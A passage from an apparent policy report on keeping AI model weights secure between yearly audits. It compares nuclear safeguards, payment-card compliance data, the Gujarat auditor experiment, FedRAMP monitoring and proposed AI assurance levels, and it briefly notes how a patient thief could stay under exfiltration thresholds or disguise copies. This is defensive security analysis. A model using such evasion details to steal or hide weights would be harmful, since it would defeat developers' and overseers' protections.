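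Victims first learned of the intrusion from their own staff in 52 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, from an outside organisation in 34 per cent, and from the attackers in 14 per cent. If a thief kept stolen weights private, an AI developer would probably get no warning from an outside organisation or from the thief, so it would have to depend more on its own detection than these victims did.

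### Attackers who change faster than the audit

A control can work as designed and still become less useful between audits. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* summary (Kutscher, 2026), attackers now begin to exploit software flaws an estimated seven days before a patch is available, on average. A company that installs every critical patch within three days of its release would pass an audit of that rule, but an attacker could still have had ten days to use the flaw.

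Some flaws stay secret for much longer. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found a median of five years between when a developer of attack tools discovers a zero-day and when an outsider detects it. In that time, an annual auditor could correctly find five times that the company had installed all the available patches.

Criminals have also become faster at working together. Kutscher reports that in 2022, a group that had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group, which might then steal data or demand a ransom. By 2025, the median was 22 seconds. A company rule that gives staff four hours to look at minor alerts might have been adequate in 2022 but is now far too slow, and an auditor who tests only whether staff followed the rule would miss this.

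Anthropic says it will reassess its risks as often as changes in threats require. This is more sensible than reassessing on a fixed date each year, but the company decides which changes are large enough to require a reassessment. An auditor could test whether the company reassesses often enough by picking a few attack methods that emerged in the past year and asking when the company first considered each one.

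### How nuclear inspectors choose their interval

The yearly interval for security audits suits accounting calendars, whereas nuclear inspectors base their timing on how quickly someone could misuse the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, it sets target times for detecting a diversion, called timeliness detection goals, and uses them to decide how often to inspect.

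The goals follow roughly from conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's estimates in the 2022 edition assume that the country has already built the factories and tested the process.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal in the 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
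| Unirradiated compounds of the same materials | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency may set longer goals for a country once it has concluded that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Cochran (2005) criticizes these goals in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. He finds the estimate of 7 to 10 days reasonable, partly because he calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he is puzzled that the goal for the same material is a month, since a country could have the parts ready three weeks before the inspectors arrive. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries made inspections less frequent than the goals required,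 and that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

The agency's reasoning leads to a very short interval when applied to weights. A well-prepared thief may run the stolen copy within hours or days, so the best chance to stop him is while he is still copying. The interval between checks should therefore depend on the limit on outgoing data. At 10 megabits per second, a team that reliably recognised a theft at its weekly check would stop it before the thief had more than about 38 per cent of the file. At a gigabit per second, the team would have to check every hour or two to stop the theft at the same point.

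### Unannounced inspections

The IAEA also has ways to stop a country from preparing for its inspectors. Countries normally get at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and a week's elsewhere. But inspectors may make some routine visits without notice or on random dates. By contrast, an ISO certification body must agree its audit dates with the company in advance.

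At some plants that make nuclear fuel, the agency combines random visits with prompt reporting. The operator sends operating data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice to compare those entries with what they find. The operator therefore has to report before knowing whether anyone will check. An AI developer could do something similar by sending an outside auditor a daily list of every copy of the weights and every large transfer. The auditor could then visit on a random day and look for copies missing from the list.

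Developers might object that surprise visits would expose their secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency has dealt with this problem at uranium enrichment plants, where the centrifuge design is sensitive. Its inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, under an agreement that limits what they may do there and protects the technical details. A similar agreement could let an auditor test the approval system and count the copies of the weights without reading research code.

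### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The comparison fails at the most important point. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so no later count will reveal the theft. Diverted plutonium, like the pharmacy's stolen pills, is missing from the stock, so inspectors who measure the stock in December can discover a diversion from March.

The nearest equivalent is to measure what leaves, which nuclear inspectors have found can be hard when a lot of material is moving. Cochran estimates that measurements at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel are uncertain by 0.5 to 1 per cent of the amount processed. He argues that a country with a large plant could therefore divert enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without detection. Heavy customer traffic can similarly hide an outgoing copy of the weights.

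The IAEA also has to consider that the inspected country may be diverting the material itself, whereas an AI developer usually wants to keep its weights secret, and the thief is more likely to be an outsider or a single employee. This makes the developer more willing to help catch a thief than a country with a secret weapons programme would be, but not necessarily more willing to reveal a lapse that embarrasses its management.

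### What audits do besides catching lapses

Much of an audit's value lies in deterrence, which its chance of catching a ten-day lapse doesn't measure. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which Cochran quotes, aims in part to deter the diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection". The same could apply inside a company. A manager who knows that an auditor will later examine the whole year's approvals has a reason not to switch off the approval step, even if the auditor has only a 50% chance of finding out.

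Audits can also improve the controls before anything goes wrong. Anthropic reports that outside auditors who reviewed its early design for the new protections suggested important improvements. It doesn't say what they were, and a company has an interest in describing its audits as useful, but the claim is plausible. If preparing for audits and acting on the findings cut each control's yearly chance of failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that all fifty get through the year without failing would rise from 36 per cent to about 61 per cent. That would be worth far more than a 2.7 per cent chance of catching a lapse in progress.

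How much a future audit deters theft depends on who is considering the theft. An engineer with a career and a home nearby has a lot to lose if an auditor finds his name in the logs eight months later. A foreign intelligence officer working from abroad has much less to fear, particularly if he used the engineer's password, because the logs would then show the engineer's name.

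## How audited organisations have fared, and whether auditors report the truth

Companies that handle payment cards have had yearly security assessments for about two decades, so there is a long record of how well their controls hold up between assessments. Card thieves, like thieves of model weights, take a copy and leave the original in place. But card thieves usually spend money with the stolen numbers, and banks can trace the fraudulent charges back to the shop the numbers were stolen from, whereas someone who runs stolen weights in private leaves no such trail.

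### Payment-card security between assessments

An industry council writes the card security rules, called the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The version that applied until March 2024 had 12 main requirements, from encrypting card numbers to testing networks, divided into 79 controls. Companies have to keep every applicable control in place all year, but many don't, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security assessments, has published figures on card security since 2010.

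The figures come from interim assessments, done several months before the official yearly one. Verizon counts a company as fully compliant if the assessor finds every control in place at that point. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures give a reasonable estimate of how many still met the standard.

| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
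|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4 per cent | 6.8 per cent |
| 2016 | 55.4 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| 2017 | 52.2 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| 2018 | 36.7 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| 2019 | 27.9 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| 2020 | 43.4 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| 2021 | 38.9 per cent | 5.9 per cent |
| 2022 | 32.4 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| 2023 | 14.3 per cent | 4.5 per cent |

Earlier results were worse. Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (March 2015) put the failure rate at nearly 80 per cent. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) gave Verizon's figure for full compliance in 2013 as 11.1 per cent, up 3.6 points from 2012. A Verizon director said that figure came from a "first assessment", so it may not be fully comparable with the later ones. The 2024 edition appears to be the latest, and Verizon's *PCI DSS requirements for banks*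 still quotes its figure of 14.3 per cent.

The large drop in 2023 is based on few companies. Verizon doesn't give the number, but its percentages fit 63 companies in 2023, nine of them fully compliant, and 34 in 2022, eleven fully compliant. If these were random samples, the true share could plausibly have been between 8 and 25 per cent in 2023 and between 19 and 49 per cent in 2022. Verizon also suggests that many companies were busy preparing for the new version of the standard. The general pattern is more reliable than any single year's figure. In seven of the nine years, more than half of the companies had let something lapse.

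The samples weren't random, either. Six assessment firms, including Verizon, contributed anonymous results from their own clients. Verizon doesn't know what share of the world's assessments these cover, and accepts that "bias undoubtedly exists". The direction of the bias is hard to tell, because companies that suspect a problem may be more likely to pay for an interim assessment, but so may unusually careful ones.

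Full compliance is also a strict measure, because a company fails it whether it is missing one document or has stopped testing its network. On average, the companies in 2023 were missing only 4.5 per cent of their controls. If each of the 79 controls had been missing independently with that probability, only about 2.6 per cent of companies would have had all of them in place. The actual share was more than five times that, so the failures probably cluster in certain companies. This supports the earlier doubt about treating controls as independent when estimating how confidence in an audit decays.

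### Which controls lapse

Some kinds of control last much better than others. In 2023, 90.5 per cent of companies still met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks, and 87.3 per cent still limited access to people who needed it. Only 47.6 per cent met the requirement to test their systems and networks regularly. That requirement had the lowest compliance in every year from 2014 to 2023.

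Encryption tends to keep working once it is set up, whereas someone has to scan for security flaws every quarter and deal with the results. Verizon found that 38.5 per cent of companies failed the control on these scans in 2023. About 28 per cent lacked a proper inventory of the systems covered by the standard, about 25 per cent had fallen behind on security patches, and 15 per cent had not kept their logs for the required year.

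AI developers need much the same routines to protect their weights. An up-to-date inventory could reveal a copy on a forgotten test server, and an auditor can use old logs to find a lapse that has already ended. If developers resemble card companies, controls built into the software, such as requiring a second approval, will probably last longer than weekly tasks done by staff, such as reviewing outgoing traffic. An auditor with limited time could check the weekly tasks first.

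A company that fails its interim assessment can fix the problems and still pass the official one a few months later, and its customers see only the clean result. A SOC 2 Type 2 report should be more informative, because it covers the whole audit period and the company can't go back and run a scan it missed in the spring. The card standard contains a few tests that also cover a period, such as checking that the company ran all four quarterly scans, but Verizon describes its assessments as judgements about a point in time.

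### The Target breach

The best-known breach of a certified company happened at Target, a large US retailer. Gregg Steinhafel, then its chief executive, said Target was certified under the card standard in September 2013. By late November, intruders had entered the network with a contractor's stolen login details and planted malicious software on the tills. Between November 27 and December 15, they collected about 40 million card numbers.

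In March 2014, staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reported in an analysis of the attack that Target's security software had raised alerts about the malicious programs and that the company had failed to act on them. Target learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted it in mid-December 2013.

The theft began between eight and twelve weeks after the certification, well within the three months that a bridge letter can customarily cover. The dates alone don't show whether the assessor missed a weakness in September or a control stopped working later. A yearly assessment may also have been unable to test for some of the failure. An assessor could have confirmed in September that the detection software was running, but not that staff would respond to a particular alert in November.

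The Target breach shows that a recent certificate doesn't guarantee that nothing will be stolen before the next audit. But one breach can't show how often certified companies lose data, and people remember this one because so much went wrong.

### The claim that no compliant company suffers a breach

People in the card industry often reply that the breached companies weren't really following the standard. Verizon, for example, announced with its 2017 report that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. As a group, these organisations also did worse than others on 10 of the 12 requirements.

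This is some evidence that the controls help. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, and 55.4 per cent of companies were fully compliant, as in Verizon's 2016 sample, the chance that ten breached companies would all be not fully compliant would be 0.03 per cent. With full compliance at 14.3 per cent, as in 2023, that chance would be about 21 per cent, so the same result would be much weaker evidence.

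Hindsight also biases the comparison. After a breach, investigators search the network for whatever let the intruder in, and with 79 controls to check, they will usually find one that wasn't working. The intruder may even have switched it off. An assessor on a routine visit has less time and less reason to look there. If two companies have the same hidden weakness, the one that suffers a breach is more likely to be recorded as non-compliant.

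The industry defends the standard by claiming that every certified company that suffered a breach had stopped complying by then or had never complied. Even if this is true, it means that those companies' certificates were wrong when customers needed them, and that outsiders can't rely on a certificate to judge whether a company meets the standard now.

The PCI Security Standards Council writes the security standard for payment card data. In *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, its chief technology officer warned that companies should never see compliance as the end goal. He thought the standard protects data when companies implement and maintain it properly, and added that the council doesn't enforce it.

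### Why breach rates are hard to compare

A better test would compare breaches at certified companies with breaches at similar uncertified ones. This is difficult because companies choose whether to seek a certificate. Those with large security budgets can more easily afford an audit, so certified companies might have fewer breaches even if the audit achieved nothing. But companies with valuable data attract more thieves, and their customers are more likely to demand a certificate.

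Certified companies may also be better at noticing a breach. In an invented example, 1,000 certified companies suffer 40 thefts in a year and notice 30, while 1,000 uncertified companies suffer 60 and notice 24. Anyone who counted reported thefts would conclude that certification makes companies less safe, although the certified group had a third fewer thefts.

There is little public evidence on how audited organisations have fared. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of seven US security compliance regimes, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) could not draw firm conclusions about which approaches lead to the best security. They attributed this to limited public data on how well the regulated organisations perform. Frontier AI developers are even harder to assess because there are only a handful of them, they differ in many ways besides their audits, and a theft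 of weights may never become known.

### What happens when someone checks

RAND's researchers lacked good figures on breaches, so they relied mainly on case studies from industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. Their clearest finding is about organisations that assess their own compliance. Under HIPAA, the US law that protects health information, the government at first relied mostly on such self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread non-compliance, and many of those audited lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

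The US Department of Defense similarly let contractors attest that they were following its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found contractors that didn't require a second form of identification at login, dealt poorly with known security flaws and failed to protect sensitive information. The department has since begun to require independent assessments from many contractors before it awards them work.

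Some of those contractors may have lied, but others probably believed what they signed. Either way, the results are a good reason to be cautious about bridge letters, which also rest on management's own statements. We can't infer from them how often such statements are wrong at AI developers, which have more money and security specialists than a small medical practice.

Outside checks had failings of their own, as the RAND study describes.

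| Regime | Some of the checks | Problem that Mitch and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Health information | Audits of a sample, breach reports and complaints | Too few investigators, and audits with too narrow a scope |
| Payment cards | Assessments and automated network scans | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses obtained certificates |
| Cloud services for government | Automated scans and a formal authorisation | Delays, which led some agencies to use unauthorised services |
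| Chemical plants | Government review of each plant's security plan | Cybersecurity guidance that went more than ten years without an update |
| Nuclear plants | Operators' reports and targeted inspections | None |

Mitch and colleagues don't say which regime verifies best. The nuclear regime looks strongest on paper, because operators must report events that could compromise security, inspectors concentrate on plants with repeated or serious problems, and the regulator can suspend or revoke a licence. They mention no failings in nuclear verification, but that doesn't mean they looked for failings and found none. The nuclear regime also has a lot of legal power and public money.

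The health regime applies to more than a million organisations, which is too many for its overseer to cover. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. Oversight of AI need not have this problem. If there were only ten frontier developers to watch, 60 inspectors would be enough to keep six at each developer all year.

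A regulator also has to respond to bad findings. The US regimes mostly used penalties sparingly and gave organisations time to fix problems. That seems sensible for a hospital with an out-of-date risk assessment, but it is riskier for a developer whose weights are exposed. RAND's researchers sketch a possible regime for AI that would allow 90 days to fix moderate problems and 30 to fix critical ones. A thief might need only hours to steal the weights, so a regulator would also need the power to demand a stopgap the same day, such as disconnecting the storage system.

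Their sketch includes two kinds of check that don't rely on an auditor's yearly visit. Government specialists would try to break into the developer's systems, and employees could report violations in confidence, with legal protection against retaliation. Employee reporting could help a great deal between audits, because if a manager switches off the approval system after the auditor leaves, several engineers will probably know within days.

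### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

An independent audit is useful only if the auditor reports what she finds. Even an honest auditor may feel some pressure to pass a doubtful case when the company she audits pays her and decides whether to hire her again.

An invented example shows how the fear of losing a client can make leniency the better choice for an auditor. Suppose an audit firm earns $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. A harsh report carries a 30 per cent chance of losing the client, which is an expected loss of $150,000. A lenient report carries a 2 per cent chance of being found out, which would cost the firm $2 million in damages and lost business, so the expected loss is $40,000.

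If somebody else regularly repeats the auditor's tests, honesty can become the cheaper choice. At a 20 per cent chance of discovery, leniency has an expected cost of $400,000. Clients could also lose the power to dismiss their auditor, so that a harsh report would cost the audit firm nothing. Professional pride, licensing rules and fear of scandal matter too, and many auditors would report the truth even if leniency paid better, but a relying party can't tell which auditors would.

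The chance that anyone will discover an auditor's wrong approval is probably low for weight security in particular. A company whose accounts were wrongly approved may run out of money, and people will then ask how the auditor missed the problem. But if someone quietly copies model weights after an auditor wrongly approved the controls on them, perhaps nobody will ever have a reason to reread the report.

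Auditors who also give advice have a further conflict of interest, because an auditor who helped design a control may find it awkward to report the next year that it doesn't work. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in the regimes they studied often helped organisations understand the rules and close gaps, which probably improved security.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI developers be required to disclose their financial relationships, and that people moving between an AI company and an audit firm observe a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A body modelled on the PCAOB would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

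### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured the pollution in its smoke and waste water and reported the readings to the state regulator. In a field experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different way of paying these auditors.

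The economists worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. They chose about half of the factories at random and changed the arrangements for their audits in several ways:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory had no say over the money;
- they sent independent technicians to repeat a random selection of the measurements;
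- in the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

The other factories stayed under the old audit system, and technicians repeated measurements there too. Auditors had reported that about 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but according to the repeat measurements about 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, a pattern that would not have appeared if auditors had visited the factories and measured the pollution honestly.

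Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as within the limit when it was not. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the group under the old rules, a modest change relative to the normal differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

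Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence. The two groups of factories were alike at the start apart from chance differences, so the results avoid the selection effects that distort comparisons of certified and uncertified companies. But the economists changed several things at once, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The repeat measurements may have mattered more than the central fund, or less.

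### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI developers

Security audits share the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat, which is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Security auditors may still falsify results far less often, since many work for large firms with reputations to protect, and business customers may read their reports closely. But the experiment shows that an audit market can fail badly while its reports still look normal.

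A central fund would be fairly simple to set up. Each developer could pay in a fixed amount, and an insurers' association or a regulator would manage the fund and hire the auditors. Illinois, where annual audits are due to begin in 2028, might be one place to try it.

Random assignment would be harder, because few firms can judge whether a developer could withstand a foreign intelligence service, and a developer has good reason to be careful about whom it lets near its weights. The fund's manager could draw the auditor at random from a short list of vetted firms and let the developer object on specific grounds, such as a firm's work for a competitor. Even with three firms on the list, the developer couldn't threaten to switch auditors after a harsh report.

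Repeat checks may be the most useful of the reforms. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney and take another reading. Many tests of weight security can be repeated in the same way, such as submitting an access request with only one approval or timing the transfer of a large file. A second auditor can also review the same 25 access records and compare her results with the first auditor's.

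A second auditor could check the first one's work by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose the first auditor reported 50 tests and invented the results of three. If the second auditor repeats ten of the 50, she has about a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one of the invented ones. An audit firm that invented results at several clients would probably soon be caught. The second auditor has to come soon after the first, though. If she finds in June that a control doesn't work, the first auditor can say, perhaps correctly, that it worked in March.

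Judgements are harder to repeat than measurements. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer screens its staff carefully enough, so their disagreement doesn't prove that one of them lied. Repeat checks would therefore push auditors to report accurately on tests with a clear result, but would have less effect on the rest of the audit report.

The pollution auditors also had instruments that measured the harm directly. Better incentives could make a security auditor report truthfully that the approval system failed for two weeks in July, but they wouldn't help her find out whether anyone had used the failure to steal the weights.

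Honest reports also do little good unless their readers can act on them. In Gujarat, the regulator could fine the dirtiest factories or shut them down. An AI developer's customers may not mind much if an auditor tells them the model's weights are poorly protected, as long as their own data is safe and the model keeps working. The people with most to lose from a theft may not be customers, and under the usual restrictions on SOC 2 reports, they might never see the auditor's findings.

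## Continuous monitoring and certificates that can lapse

Even an honest auditor who visits once a year will usually report a failed control months after it failed. Continuous monitoring shortens that delay by repeating automated checks of controls between full audits and sending the results to someone who can act on them. An automated check costs far less than an auditor's visit, so a company can repeat it every hour.

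### How a monitoring cycle works

The company first chooses a condition that software can test. "Access to the weights is secure" is too vague to test, but software can check whether the access system refuses a request with only one approval.

Suppose a program requests access to the weights every hour with only one approval, and checks that the request is refused, as the approved state requires. If a software update in June removes the requirement for a second approval, the next request succeeds and the program alerts the engineer on duty. She has to decide whether the fault is in the access system or the test, and if she isn't sure, she blocks all access to the weights while she finds out. Her team then restores the requirement and searches the log for anyone who opened the weights with one approval while the control was off. The company tells the relying party how long that was and what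 the search found.

With hourly checks, an alert comes on average half an hour after a failure. If an engineer reads it within 20 minutes and takes another ten to block access, the weights are exposed for about an hour. But if nobody reads a Friday evening alert until Monday morning, they are exposed for about 60 hours, and checking every minute would save only half an hour of that. A thief with a gigabit connection can copy two terabytes in 4.4 hours, so somebody has to answer alerts at night and at weekends.

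A company could improve its security a great deal through continuous monitoring without telling outsiders what the monitoring found, but they would have no more assurance than before.

### A monitoring plan for model weights

Suppose a research cluster holds a two-terabyte model. Its outgoing connection is limited to 100 megabits per second, and researchers normally send out about 10 gigabytes a day.

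| What the software checks | Approved state | Interval | Escalation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | 12 copies, each with an owner, a location and an expiry date | Daily, and whenever someone saves a file above 100 gigabytes | Software disconnects a machine with an unlisted copy. If nobody explains the copy within four hours, the security chief treats it as a theft |
| People and services allowed to read the weights | 15 people and four services on a signed list | Every 15 minutes | Software removes any extra permission. If anyone has used it, the company tells its outside auditor within 24 hours |
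| Outgoing traffic | About 10 gigabytes a day | Every minute | At 10 gigabytes in an hour, an engineer investigates. At 100 gigabytes in a day, software cuts the connection. At 600 gigabytes in 30 days, the security chief investigates |

A thief who used the whole connection would set off the first traffic alert after about 13 minutes and lose the connection after a little over two hours, with at most 5 per cent of the file. A patient thief could stay below all three thresholds. Ordinary traffic accounts for 300 of the 600 gigabytes allowed in 30 days, so he could take the other 300 each period and have the whole file in about 200 days. The company could lower the 30-day threshold, but researchers would then exceed it more often for innocent reasons.

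The permission check is evidence for claim (a), that the controls still work. The traffic check is some evidence for claim (b), that nobody has taken the weights, if it covers every connection out of the cluster. The inventory matters for both claims because an unlisted copy may sit outside all the other controls, even though it isn't itself a theft.

Software can look for copies of the weights by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of the approved weights, but encrypting a file or converting it to another format changes its fingerprint. The example therefore also includes a rule about large files, though a careful insider could evade it by splitting the copy into pieces.

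### FedRAMP's scans, lists and yearly assessments

The US government has run a large scheme of this kind, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), since 2011. It certifies cloud services, including OpenAI's government products, for use by federal agencies.

For most of its history, the scheme has used a type of certification now called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue of controls. Providers traditionally scanned their systems for known software flaws every month and kept a list, called a Plan of Action and Milestones, of weaknesses they still had to fix. An independent assessor examined the service every year, usually testing a rotating selection of the controls.

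FedRAMP itself now criticizes this routine in *What's Changing in 2026*, which says that for most people involved, "continuous monitoring" had come to mean vulnerability scans, and that providers mostly used the remediation lists to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. A monthly scan for outdated software wouldn't detect that someone had switched off an approval step or made an extra copy of a file.

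The Consolidated Rules for 2026 took effect on July 4, 2026, although existing Rev5 providers have until 2027 to adopt many of them. The rules replace the remediation list with a list of accepted weaknesses, which is a more accurate description of what providers were doing. They also rename continuous monitoring "ongoing certification", and a provider that fails to carry it out will lose its certificate.

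### What FedRAMP 20x changes

FedRAMP 20x is a newer type of certification than Rev5 and relies more heavily on automated checks. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) calls 20x "the new way" but adds that Rev5 won't disappear immediately. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

Certificates now come in four classes, A to D, with the strictest rules in class D. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the intervals below, some of which are required and others only recommended.

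| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that machines and software are in the approved state, under 20x | Monthly (recommended) | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | No interval given |
| The same check under Rev5 | No interval given | Monthly (recommended) | Monthly | Monthly |
| Look for weaknesses in systems whose settings tend to drift | Every 3 months (recommended) | Monthly (recommended) | Every 14 days (recommended) | Every 7 days (recommended) |
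| Fix or reduce the most serious weaknesses reachable from the internet and likely to be exploited | 4 days (recommended) | 4 days (recommended) | 2 days (recommended) | 12 hours (recommended) |

In class C under 20x, the next check would come, on average, a day and a half after a setting failed. If the failure was as serious as the last row describes, the provider would then have two more days to reduce the danger. That makes three and a half days, plus the time staff need to judge how serious the failure is. This is much better than the average of eight months that readers of a yearly report wait to learn of a lapse, but still far too slow to stop a thief who needs only hours.

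Providers must also treat a failure in their own detection process as a vulnerability. A similar rule would be useful for AI developers. It would have required OpenAI to find, rate and repair the broken monitor that let the company lose API audit logs unnoticed. FedRAMP's new detection rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027.

Each 20x certificate is based on a set of Key Security Indicators, such as whether the provider restricts network traffic and logs changes. According to FedRAMP (2026), a class C provider needs at least two automated ways of checking each indicator, and a class D provider needs four. A second method helps when the first one breaks, unless both depend on the same faulty log.

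Automation hasn't replaced the yearly assessment. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires one for classes B, C and D. Under 20x, the assessment must cover every Key Security Indicator. Under Rev5, assessors test a core group of controls each year and must test all applicable controls within three years. Under both, assessors must examine the actual safeguards, including the underlying code where appropriate, and can't rely on documents or screenshots alone.

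FedRAMP also expects a provider's outside assessment to be no more than three months old when the provider applies. If it is between three and nine months old, a recognised assessor can bring it up to date by reviewing what has changed since. This review serves a similar purpose to a bridge letter, except that an outsider does it. Class A is more lenient and accepts a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months, along with a bridge letter if there is one.

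### How agencies learn of a problem

Under FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), a provider must send its government customers a report every three months. The report summarises past and planned changes, the weaknesses the provider has accepted, and any reportable incidents. If there were none, the provider attests to that.

The provider writes this report, so the statement about incidents has the same weakness as a bridge letter. But the report has a fixed list of contents, and the provider can lose its certificate if it stops sending reports. Customers must also have a way to ask questions, and the provider must share an anonymous summary of the answers. After an incident, the provider must follow its initial report with updates on the cause, the signs of intrusion and the recovery, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the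 law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

These quarterly reports replace monthly submissions, so a provider may now check its systems every three days but send customers a routine summary only every three months. Fewer reports may still be an improvement if people read them.

Federal agencies have not always fully monitored the cloud systems they oversee. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how four agencies oversaw eight cloud systems. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the agencies had fully performed continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. Most agencies had a plan, but they did not always review what the provider sent. In 2023, GAO had examined four other agencies and found gaps in their monitoring too.

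Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, and GAO finished its work in June, before the new rules took effect. It also studied the customers' oversight, so its results don't show how often the providers' own monitoring caught an intruder. But a business that rents an AI model is probably even less likely to read a quarterly report carefully, because, unlike these agencies, it has no legal duty to watch its provider.

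A FedRAMP certificate for a government chatbot, like a SOC 2 report on a product, may not cover the cluster that trains the developer's next model.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed auditing AI developers as whole companies. They warn that an audit of the public API alone could miss badly protected weights. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a given audit can justify.

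| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. API tests of one system and a few internal documents | Obvious gaps in the company's policies and safeguards | Anything hidden, and differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months. Internal records, interviews and some continuous monitoring | Carelessness, selective reporting and basic failures of security controls | Problems outside the auditor's sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
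| AAL-3, high | Several years. Access to every system and decision, with extensive monitoring | Most concealment, and changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks built into hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

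They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain, but $5 million a year would be only about 6 per cent of the $78 million that OpenAI reportedly spent training GPT-4, and newer models cost more. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers.

The methods are a bigger obstacle. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. At the time of writing, they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments were made soon. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

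At AAL-1, an auditor would learn very little about the security of the weights, since she mostly tests the model through the API. At AAL-2, she could find that the approval system doesn't work, but she assumes that the areas she samples resemble the rest. She could therefore miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server that is unlike the areas she sampled.

AAL-3 would provide much better evidence for claim (a), because the auditor would check all the important security procedures directly and then watch for changes over several years. She would still assume that the monitoring works as intended, which is risky if the thief is a state that can tamper with it. AAL-4 would reduce that risk with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks.

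The AAL framework mainly addresses deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues' example conclusions concern things like training runs and tests of dangerous abilities. Theft by an outsider is a different problem, because the company may know no more about it than the auditor does. AAL-4 is supposed to detect violations before they cause significant harm, which for weights means detecting the theft within hours, while the thief is still copying them.

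### Reviews that match the pace of change

Checking everything at the same interval would waste effort on things that rarely change and miss things that change every day. Brundage and colleagues propose three kinds of review. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Events such as a training run, a release or an incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, including configurations and API behaviour.

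Classing a company's "security posture" as slow to change makes sense for the overall design of its defences, but the list of people who can read the weights may change several times a day. A developer would do better with a yearly review of the design and hourly checks of the permissions.

For weights, useful triggers for an extra review would include:

- moving a copy to a new building or cloud supplier;
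- raising the limit on outgoing data;
- replacing the access system;
- finding an intruder anywhere in the company's network.

An auditor who comes a week after the company replaces its access system can test the new one right away, so it doesn't protect the weights for months untested. She can also concentrate on what changed, so the visit may take days rather than weeks.

### Certificates that lapse

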